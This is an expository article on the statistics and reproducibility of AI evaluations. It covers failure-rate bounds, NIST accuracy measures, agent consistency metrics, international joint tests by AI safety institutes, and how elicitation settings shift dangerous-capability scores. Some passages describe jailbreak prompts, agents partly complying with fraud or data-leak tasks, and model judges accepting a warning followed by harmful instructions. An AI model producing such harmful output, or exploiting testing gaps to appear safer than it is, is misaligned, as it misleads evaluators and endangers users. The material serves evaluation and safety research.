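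*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, requires 29 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A limit of one in a million would take about three million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) stresses that ordinary benchmarks are big enough to test for rates around 1%. With 299 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of being wrongly certified, and the AdvBench benchmark has 520 harmful requests. Weaker conclusions need fewer trials. For example, 138 prompts without a failure double the odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1%.

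These figures hold only if the grader recognizes every success and the trials are independent, so 299 rewordings of ten requests would not qualify. False alarms inflate the measured rate. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce an apparent rate of 1% even if every answer were harmless.

Requiring every one of 299 trials to be clean can fail companies whose models are well within the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing. A much longer test that allowed a few successes would pass such models more often, but it would cost more. A low rate per attempt also may not be reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. At 3% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A clause on dangerous capability therefore has to specify whether its limit applies to one attempt or to many.

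### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The calculations so far treat the test items as a sample from a larger population of similar questions, but a clause might concern only the items themselves. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name both quantities in the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

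The distinction can decide whether a system passes. Suppose repeated runs showed that two thirds of the variance in our example comes from the choice of items. If the clause requires "80% of these 200 items", that variance no longer counts, and the standard error falls from 2.7 to 1.5 points. The lower limit at 95% confidence is then 80.5%, so the system passes under guarded acceptance. The same 166 correct answers are not enough if the clause requires "80% of questions of this kind". But the narrower clause guarantees less, because users will ask questions that are not in the set.

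Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. They compared ordinary averages with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical technique common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

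ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

where P is the probability that a given language model answers a given question correctly. Each language model has its own ability, and the difficulties of the questions follow a bell curve. The evaluator estimates all these values together from the full table of answers.

NIST's *New Report* shows that the method of analysis hardly changed the accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond but did change their uncertainty. For benchmark accuracy, the simple standard error made the intervals much too wide because it included variation from sampling questions, although the questions were fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals were valid but wide. Running several trials per question narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an evaluator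 could tell which model was better on the test but not which was better at that kind of question.

The GLMM also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the first, which asks about small tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the second, which asks whether logical arguments are valid, their answers to each question were less consistent. To make the score more precise, a laboratory would gain more from extra questions on the first task and from extra runs on the second.

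Evaluators can check some of the assumptions behind the narrower intervals, for instance by examining the estimated question difficulties. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, which suggests that the labels are wrong or don't reflect what is hard for models. The assumption that the questions resemble a random sample is harder to check. Developers seldom choose questions randomly, and if the set is unrepresentative, the interval for generalized accuracy will be narrow but will describe the wrong population of questions.

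### Consistency as a separate requirement

Two agents can have the same average success rate of 80% but fail in different ways. One might always succeed on the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other 20, so its owner can avoid giving it those 20. The other might have an 80% chance of success on every task, so it could fail on any of them. Its chance of completing a given task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

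An agent's average score can differ widely from the share of tasks it solves at least once or every time. In one setup, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports that another agent solved an average of 39.6% of a group of 32 planning problems per run, but only 21.9% in all three runs. A limit on a dangerous capability should apply to the share of tasks solved at least once, since an attacker needs only one success. For a safeguard that must work every time, the requirement should apply to the share solved in every run.

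Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures that try to separate reliability from average accuracy. They borrowed the main categories from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and consume similar resources.
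- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety combines how often an agent breaks set rules with how serious the violations are.

The researchers measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and average it over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In the example above, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.36. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

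Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Each agent did every task five times, with further runs using reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate faults. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents coped well with broken tools but often did worse when instructions were reworded. The newest models broke fewer rules and were better at judging how confident to be. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so.

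A committee could not turn these measures into a standard just by setting a pass mark. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others, because it fails consistently. A standard that requires consistency must therefore also require accuracy. The results also rest on only two benchmarks, with one set of tools for each, and a model judge assessed the rule violations. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but the Princeton team used only 26 because another group had found errors in the other 24. Those errors had made agents look overconfident when they were right and the answer key was wrong.

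Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) urged NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of benchmark testing. The case for repeated runs is strong, but the preprint behind the comment used an incorrect formula for outcome consistency. The formula gave a score of zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome, and the team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake. A standard that had copied the original formula would have given the same consistency score to an agent that succeeded in four of five runs and one that succeeded in three.

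## Whether different laboratories get the same result

A company whose model fails a test at one laboratory could take the model to another. If the second laboratory passes it under the same clause, the certificate depends on who did the testing. Neither laboratory's error bars would show this, because they include only the variation expected if that laboratory repeated its own test.

### One item, many laboratories

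Metrologists look for such disagreement with an interlaboratory study, in which several laboratories apply one written method to the same item. Each laboratory measures the item several times and submits its figures before seeing anyone else's. ISO 5725, the series of standards on this design, treats each reading as a sum:

y = m + B + e

Here m is the average over all laboratories, B is the amount by which one laboratory's readings are consistently high or low, and e is the random error of a single reading. A laboratory can reduce e, but not B, by averaging repeated readings. Like the error from an inspector's worn weights, B shows up only when others measure the same item.

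Suppose three laboratories each weigh a steel block twice. The first gets 1,000.1 and 1,000.3 g, the second 1,000.6 and 1,000.8 g, and the third 999.9 and 1,000.1 g. The readings in each pair differ by 0.2 g, which gives a repeatability standard deviation of 0.14 g. But the three averages are 1,000.2, 1,000.7 and 1,000.0 g, and random error alone would rarely spread them so far apart. Their variance is 0.13. Random error accounts for 0.01 of that, which leaves 0.12 for differences between laboratories. The variance of a single reading from a randomly chosen laboratory is then

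s_R² = s_L² + s_r² = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

where s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, s_r is the one within them, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. In this case s_R is 0.37 g, more than two and a half times what any of the laboratories would have estimated by itself.

### Three institutes and one model

The closest equivalents in AI are the joint tests of the International Network, a group of government AI institutes founded in November 2024. For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is in the reference answer) with recall (how much of the reference answer the model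 gave). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these results:

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

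The differences on GSM8K were accidental. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US even used the same eight examples, yet their scores were 6.5 points apart. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their programs extracted the answer from its text in different ways. Either difference can cause a correct solution to be scored as wrong, for instance if the model reaches the limit before it states its answer. After the institutes corrected these differences, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

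On SQuAD2.0 the institutes varied the prompts on purpose to see how much they mattered, and the American team spent extra time optimizing its own. The standard deviation of the three scores is

√(((77.5 − 77.8)² + (73.3 − 77.8)² + (82.7 − 77.8)²) / 2) ≈ 4.7 points

This is more than ten times the stated uncertainties of 0.3 to 0.4. Those uncertainties were calculated correctly, but they don't account for the choice of prompt. On GSM8K, they match the simple standard error formula for the benchmark's 1,319 test questions, so they seem to describe how the score would change with other questions of the same kind.

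The standard deviation of 4.7 points is a rough estimate because it comes from only three results. If laboratories' scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 2.5 to 30 points. With ten laboratories, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The institutes also used different prompts, so the figure does not measure the reproducibility of any one method. It is closer to the spread that would result if a standard specified SQuAD2.0 and a pass mark but let each laboratory write its own prompts.

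A spread of that size would change the earlier example of a system that must get 80% of 200 items right. The standard error from the choice of items was 2.7 points, and adding a between-laboratory standard deviation of 4.7 raises the total to

√(2.7² + 4.7²) ≈ 5.4 points

Under guarded acceptance, the system would then need 178 correct answers instead of 169. Adding items would help only a little, because the required score would still be nearly 88% even with unlimited items. If the laboratories differed by only 0.9 points, as they did on GSM8K after the correction, 170 correct answers would be enough. Companies would therefore gain a lot from a method that all laboratories apply the same way.

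The corrected GSM8K scores probably exaggerate how well the institutes would agree next time. Singapore revised its result after seeing the other two, which the rules of an interlaboratory study would not allow. People look harder for mistakes in a surprising score than in one that matches everyone else's, so errors that happen to produce agreement go unnoticed. The institutes discussed registering their experiments in advance. They also acknowledged that GSM8K was probably saturated, meaning that good models score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for results to differ.

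### Agreement on the grade

Singapore's institute ran most of the tests in the second exercise, published in February 2025. It gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts in ten languages. Some prompts were about privacy, crime and intellectual property, and others tried to get around the models' safeguards. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then speakers of each language at the participating institutes graded the same responses.

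*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In the most common kind of disagreement, the response opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it.

A disagreement rate does not show how wrong the final score is, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The Japanese institute published a full breakdown for 400 prompts, in which the mistakes all went the same way. For one model, the human graders found 81 responses unacceptable, while the judge flagged 41 of these and no others. The model's share of acceptable responses was therefore 89.75% according to the judge and 79.75% according to the human graders. If a standard had required 80%,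 the model would have passed comfortably on the judge's score but narrowly failed on the human graders' score.

For the second model, the gap was less than 5 points (97.25% against 92.5%), so the size of the judge's error again depended on the model. The human graders could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, so some may have followed the judge in doubtful cases, which would make the reported disagreement too low.

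The human graders did not always agree with one another either. When a model repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident, the Chinese grader counted the attack as successful and the English grader did not. A Korean reviewer changed their verdict on a second reading. Canadian graders pointed out that some copyright prompts no longer tested misuse in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been free to copy since 2016. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in the responses, so the graders could account for up to a fifth. Only one person graded the Telugu responses, so nobody could compare that person's verdicts with a colleague's.

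After this exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) called for finer grading rubrics and for criteria agreed before the test. A rubric could specify, for example, whether a warning followed by instructions counts as a refusal. Japan and Australia had also rerun the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own systems, with the same settings, to test whether the software and hardware running the model affected the results. This was the part of the exercise most like an interlaboratory study, but the Network's summary gives no figure for the difference in results.

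Agreement was worse in the third exercise, which the Network summarized in July 2025 and reported in full in January 2026. In one of its two strands, Singapore gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, while others could lead the agent to leak sensitive information. Each agent attempted each task once. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. A summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, also titled *International joint testing exercise*, gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

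An agent leaves a longer record than a chatbot, with more steps to interpret. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some automated judges counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished. One judge labelled the outcome an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent started the task. The graders also had to decide what was harmful, for instance whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

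The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. In Farsi, one judge's errors on fraud were mostly lenient, while slightly more of its errors on sensitive information were strict than lenient. A laboratory correcting a judge's scores would therefore have to estimate the judge's errors for each language and type of task, not only for each model.

Even these rates exclude the hardest cases, which human graders marked as impossible to assess. The judges did not have that option, so the organizers left those tasks out of the comparison. Differences in how institutes handled these tasks may also explain why the report's Canadian section gives one agent's pass rate in English as 57.1% and its French section gives 60%.

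NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to use the same criteria and graders for every model they compare, and to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. This would make one laboratory's comparisons fairer, but two laboratories could both follow the advice and still grade differently unless they also shared a rubric and tried it out on the same answers.

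### Which settings a method has to fix

The other strand of the third exercise tested how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode has 79 that proved much easier. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt. They then divided the work and changed one setting at a time. This design helps identify the settings that a written method has to specify, but it can't show how much the institutes' results would have differed if each had tested the models alone.

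The researchers analysed the results with a hierarchical model, which estimates the effect of each setting while allowing for differences between tasks and between benchmarks. To their surprise, most settings had little effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most by far. Rewriting the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Agents that lost their Python tool, for example, ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes.

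Temperature was the exception, as higher values significantly reduced one model's success rate but did not affect the other's. The affected model is named as Model E in the detailed analysis and, apparently by mistake, as Model F in the list of key findings. In the fraud and leakage strand, the Korean institute varied another model's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on its safety.

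A standards committee still has reason to specify the other settings. On InterCode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to about 62% with either of two rewritten prompts, and Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with one of them. The overall effect of prompts was not significant in the hierarchical model, but changes of that size could still move an AI model across a pass mark. Seah and colleagues say that their intervals remained wide and that they had time to try only two new prompts. On SQuAD2.0, where the American and British institutes differed in both their instructions and their use of step-by-step reasoning, their scores were more than 9 points apart.

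Results also varied between repeated attempts at the same task. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so with 39. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five. The fraud and leakage results, by contrast, came from a single attempt at each task. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent was safer in one language than in another.

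The tests also had faults. Phrases such as "service unavailable", which suggest trouble with the virtual machine (the simulated computer on which the agent works), appeared in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on InterCode and 13% of Model E's. In one task, both agents failed all ten times, and the researchers found that the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

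It is unclear how much these problems affected the scores, because better agents might have found a way around them. But they would tend to lower the scores, and a low score looks reassuring in a test of dangerous capabilities.

An interlaboratory study would not necessarily reveal such faults. Sharing test software makes laboratories agree more, but it also spreads any mistake in the software to all of them. If ten laboratories all used the version with the wrong file name, they would agree closely on a success rate that was too low. When laboratories weigh a steel block, the organizers can compare their average with a calibrated reference weight, but nobody has a model whose true hacking ability is known. The nearest substitute is to confirm that someone can solve every task in the same environment and to read the transcripts of failed attempts, as Seah and colleagues recommend.

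### When laboratories build their own tests

In 2026, the Singapore and South Korea institutes took the opposite approach by agreeing on an objective and a common set of scenarios, then building separate testing pipelines (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). The 12 scenarios were ordinary office jobs, such as customer support, in which an agent might reveal data to the wrong person. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, the third exercise had shown that such jobs were difficult for agents and that automated and human graders could judge agents' performance differently.

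TinyFish's newsletter *Agents that complete the task can still leak* gives the results by institute. Singapore found that the three agents did their work both correctly and safely in 40%, 14% and 2% of runs. Korea's figures for the same agents were 8%, 3% and 0%. Both institutes ranked the agents in the same order, so a buyer choosing among them would have reached the same decision with either set of results. But if a regulator had set a pass mark between 8% and 40%, the best agent would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

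TinyFish attributes the gap to differences in the execution environment and in the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The test also used a language model to play the user, which added another source of variation. In some runs, this model stopped acting as the user and offered to help the agent being tested.

This comparison is more worrying for standards than the pilot, because a clause that described scenarios without specifying the software would leave laboratories in much the same position as the two institutes. But it involved only two laboratories and three agents, and the institutes deliberately followed their own methods. It shows how far results can diverge when laboratories agree on little more than the scenarios, but not how closely results would match if laboratories also shared a detailed protocol.

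No study has yet measured whether different laboratories get the same result when they test a requirement in a safety standard. None of the Network's first three joint exercises set a pass mark and checked whether the laboratories reached the same verdict. At most three institutes published scores for the same model on the same test, and most of the models were open and far less capable than today's best. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an update from July, covers the new guidance and plans for further work on agents.

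A study for a standard would need more laboratories, a complete written method and several models with scores close to the proposed limit, where disagreement between laboratories can change whether a model passes. The laboratories would have to submit their results before comparing them. Organizers could then publish the repeatability and reproducibility figures together, and a committee could use them to set the guard band.

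The pilot also suggests what to do when laboratories disagree. By sharing code and logs, three institutes were able to explain a gap of several points within weeks. But they were government partners who met every week and used public questions. Commercial laboratories may want to protect their software, and those that test for dangerous capabilities have to keep some of their questions secret. A standard could require laboratories to keep full logs and show them to a reference laboratory in a dispute.

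## Why dangerous-capability scores depend on how the model is tested

Laboratories that follow the same procedure may agree on a score and still underestimate a model, because the procedure does not bring out everything the model can do. Elicitation means bringing out more of a model's capabilities with better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* compares the possible gains to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computing. Attackers can use the same techniques, so a test for a dangerous capability has to anticipate how much they will get out of the model.

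### Prompts, agent software and reasoning effort

Evaluators usually change the prompt first, for example by asking the model to plan before it acts. Differences in prompts contributed to the gap between the American and British institutes' scores on SQuAD2.0. Evaluators can also change the model's tools and the agent software around it, which determines, among other things, what the model can remember.

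This software can have a very large effect, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. It does not test a dangerous capability, but its organizers, ARC Prize, run the same models in two setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup uses memory features from the model's developer, so the model keeps its private reasoning between moves and the software summarizes the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of one model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

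| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort strongly affected scores in the standard setup but barely affected them in the adapted one. An evaluator who studied effort in only one setup would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The gap between setups persisted in November 2026, when the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

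OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's staff investigated the low scores of one of its earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. A company has good reason to search for a bad setting when its model looks weak at puzzles, but much less reason when the model looks weak at cyberattacks.

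### One attempt or fifty

Evaluators also decide how many attempts a model gets. The measure pass@k is the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, pass@50 is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

In practice nobody knows p. If a model succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, evaluators can estimate pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

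pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 3 successes in 100 attempts, pass@10 is about 27%. The estimate needs at least k attempts at every task, so a laboratory that runs each task five times cannot calculate pass@50 this way.

A reader also cannot work out pass@k from an average success rate over many tasks, because the average does not show how successes are spread across those tasks. With an average of 5%, fifty attempts per task would raise the score to about 92% if every task had the same chance of success, but would leave it at 5% if the model always solved the same 5% of tasks and never solved the rest.

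Extra attempts also help more when the person using the model can tell which one succeeded. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organizing scattered information, using the answer key to pick the best of three runs added 4.5 points to the score. Without the key, combining the runs by consensus lowered the score by 0.2 points, and combining them by majority vote raised it by 0.5. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Resubmission added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. An intruder usually learns quickly whether an attack has worked, but a novice following bad laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks. A high pass@k is therefore more worrying in a cyber test than in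 a biology test.

### How long the model may work

The token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during an attempt. In the international exercise on hacking puzzles, doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, but both models tested were open models that lagged behind the best. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, tested leading models with higher limits. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of the tasks.

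Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If a standard set a limit of 10%, this model would pass at the smaller budget and fail at the larger one.

A small token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions for a week's work. The institute estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models in cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. In one simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished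 with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Larger budgets help more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using larger budgets than are usual for each. The average gain was about 12 points on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. These gains varied widely between models, and the team used only 12 of the FrontierMath problems. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the average gain was just 0.3 points when the budget rose from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, cyber tests run on small budgets are especially likely to understate what a model can do.

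### Fine-tuning and safeguards

Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which can make a model better at a type of task or less inclined to refuse it. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, whereas users of a closed model can do so only as far as the company allows. A test without fine-tuning may therefore be realistic for a closed model but underestimate what users could get an open one to do.

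Safeguards make scores harder to interpret because a refusal and a failed attempt both count as zero. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network, tells evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. Testing without safeguards measures what the model can do, while testing with them measures how much of that capability a user can access. The second result also depends on how hard the evaluators try to get around the safeguards. A standard therefore needs different tests for a clause about "the model's capability" and a clause about "help available to the public".

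Evaluators can also lower a score without meaning to. According to NAAIMES, companies that host the same model may run it with different context lengths or in compressed form, which can change its capabilities. The Network advises evaluators to check a few early results against published scores before running the full test.

### What a low score leaves open

A dangerous-capability score depends on both the model and the procedure used to test it. A limit on a dangerous capability concerns the model's highest success rate under any procedure an attacker could use. An evaluator who tries ten of these procedures finds the highest success rate among those ten. Apart from sampling error, that rate cannot exceed the highest rate an attacker could achieve, and may be far lower.

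Repeating the test more times does not remove this problem. 299 failures in a row are good evidence that the success rate is below 1% (see the earlier calculation), but only for the procedure the laboratory used. The model could succeed much more often with a different prompt or a longer run.

Evaluators can check whether the score has stopped rising. If it is still rising when the test ends, the result is only a lower bound, as AISI points out. McFadyen and colleagues found that on AISI's set of 71 short cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. A flattened curve is more reassuring, but only about the setup that produced it. In the standard setup on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's last three increases in reasoning effort added 16, 5 and 3 points. An evaluator might have guessed a ceiling in the mid-60s, but the same model scored over 98% with other software.

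Low scores are still evidence that a model lacks a capability. They are stronger evidence if evaluators have tried many different procedures, and if the model can solve easier tasks in the same setup, which makes it less likely that a broken tool caused the low scores. Evaluators have to judge how much stronger by considering what untried procedures might have shown, and confidence intervals don't account for that uncertainty.

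### Comparing models or finding their limit

ARC Prize says that its standard setup shows how models compare under the same conditions, while its adapted setup shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two setups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapted setup and Sol's from the standard one, where Astra scored 62.7%.

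Regulators have good reasons to want a fixed testing procedure. It treats companies alike, other laboratories can repeat it, and companies know in advance what they have to pass. But a procedure that suits one model may understate another's capabilities, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that a shared framework does not guarantee full elicitation. Using the strongest available elicitation gives a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve, but the score then depends on the testers' skill, and a better team may get a higher one a month later.

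NAAIMES resolves part of this conflict by requiring only that grading be uniform. Whether evaluators use the same prompts and settings for every model depends on what they want to learn. This works for a report with several results, but a certificate needs one verdict, so the drafters of a standard have to decide which result to base it on.

The token budget used in testing also affects how fast capabilities appear to grow. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, the growth trend in leading models' time horizons on cyber tasks is about 60% steeper when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A regulator that kept the smaller budget for consistency would have underestimated how quickly the risk was growing.

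### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to standardize testing effort and how laboratories report it. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to state every setting and show performance across a range of budgets instead of just one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies the idea to security agents by capping the cost of each run and tracking the success rate at every cost up to the cap. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more computing stops helping a model complete harder tasks.

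Irregular's metric, cost per success, could also help to set a budget. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 runs capped at $2 each cost $200 and succeed twice, 100 runs capped at $10 cost $1,000 and succeed 20 times, and 100 runs capped at $30 cost $3,000 and succeed 24 times. The cost per success is $100, $50 and $125, so the middle budget is the most efficient. But the largest budget produced the most successes, and a rich attacker may not care about efficiency. If every run fails, a company would want to say that its model is safe, but the metric cannot be calculated.

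Standard reporting would still be an improvement. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclose, and its examples include flexible token limits for cyber tests and success within five attempts for some weapons tests. Readers cannot easily compare effort described in such different terms. A required minimum level of spending would be of limited use, because the amount spent does not show how skillfully the testers used it. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard setup cost about $26,000, while the run that scored 99.9% in the adapted setup cost $19,000.

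Another proposal is to match the testing effort to an assumed attacker. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. A committee could specify, for example, a lone amateur with a subscription or a well-funded criminal group, and evaluators would use the prompts, tools and budget available to that attacker. This ties the test to a risk that non-specialists can discuss.

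Matching a well-funded group is hard, though. In connection with break-ins at AI companies, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, describes a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average at the limit of 50 million tokens, so $1 million would pay for 100,000 attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 300,000 failures in a row to rule out that success rate. A real target might notice the attack long before 100,000 attempts, but evaluators still cannot simply repeat everything a rich attacker could do. They would have to extrapolate from cheaper runs, and AISI is still developing methods for that. The assumption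 about attackers' resources also becomes outdated because the same money buys more tokens every year.

A safety margin would allow for capabilities the evaluators missed. If the limit is 20%, for example, a model might have to score below 10%. METR (2025) includes both strong elicitation and safety margins in its template for company safety frameworks. An inspector of shop scales can calculate a similar margin, called a guard band, from the scale's known uncertainty, but nobody has comparable figures for elicitation. In the examples above, a better procedure raised scores by between 0.3 points on HealthBench and 37 on ARC-AGI-3. A margin wide enough to cover a 37-point gain would fail nearly every model, and one based on older models may be too narrow for newer ones, because AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets.

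The last proposal deals with the opposite error, a score that is too high. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 prompts on the same 40 questions and reports the best result. If the prompts are equally good, the true success rate is 50% and the results vary independently, the best will average about 65% through luck alone. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the items into three sets that do not overlap:

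- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which evaluators do not look at until they have finished tuning.

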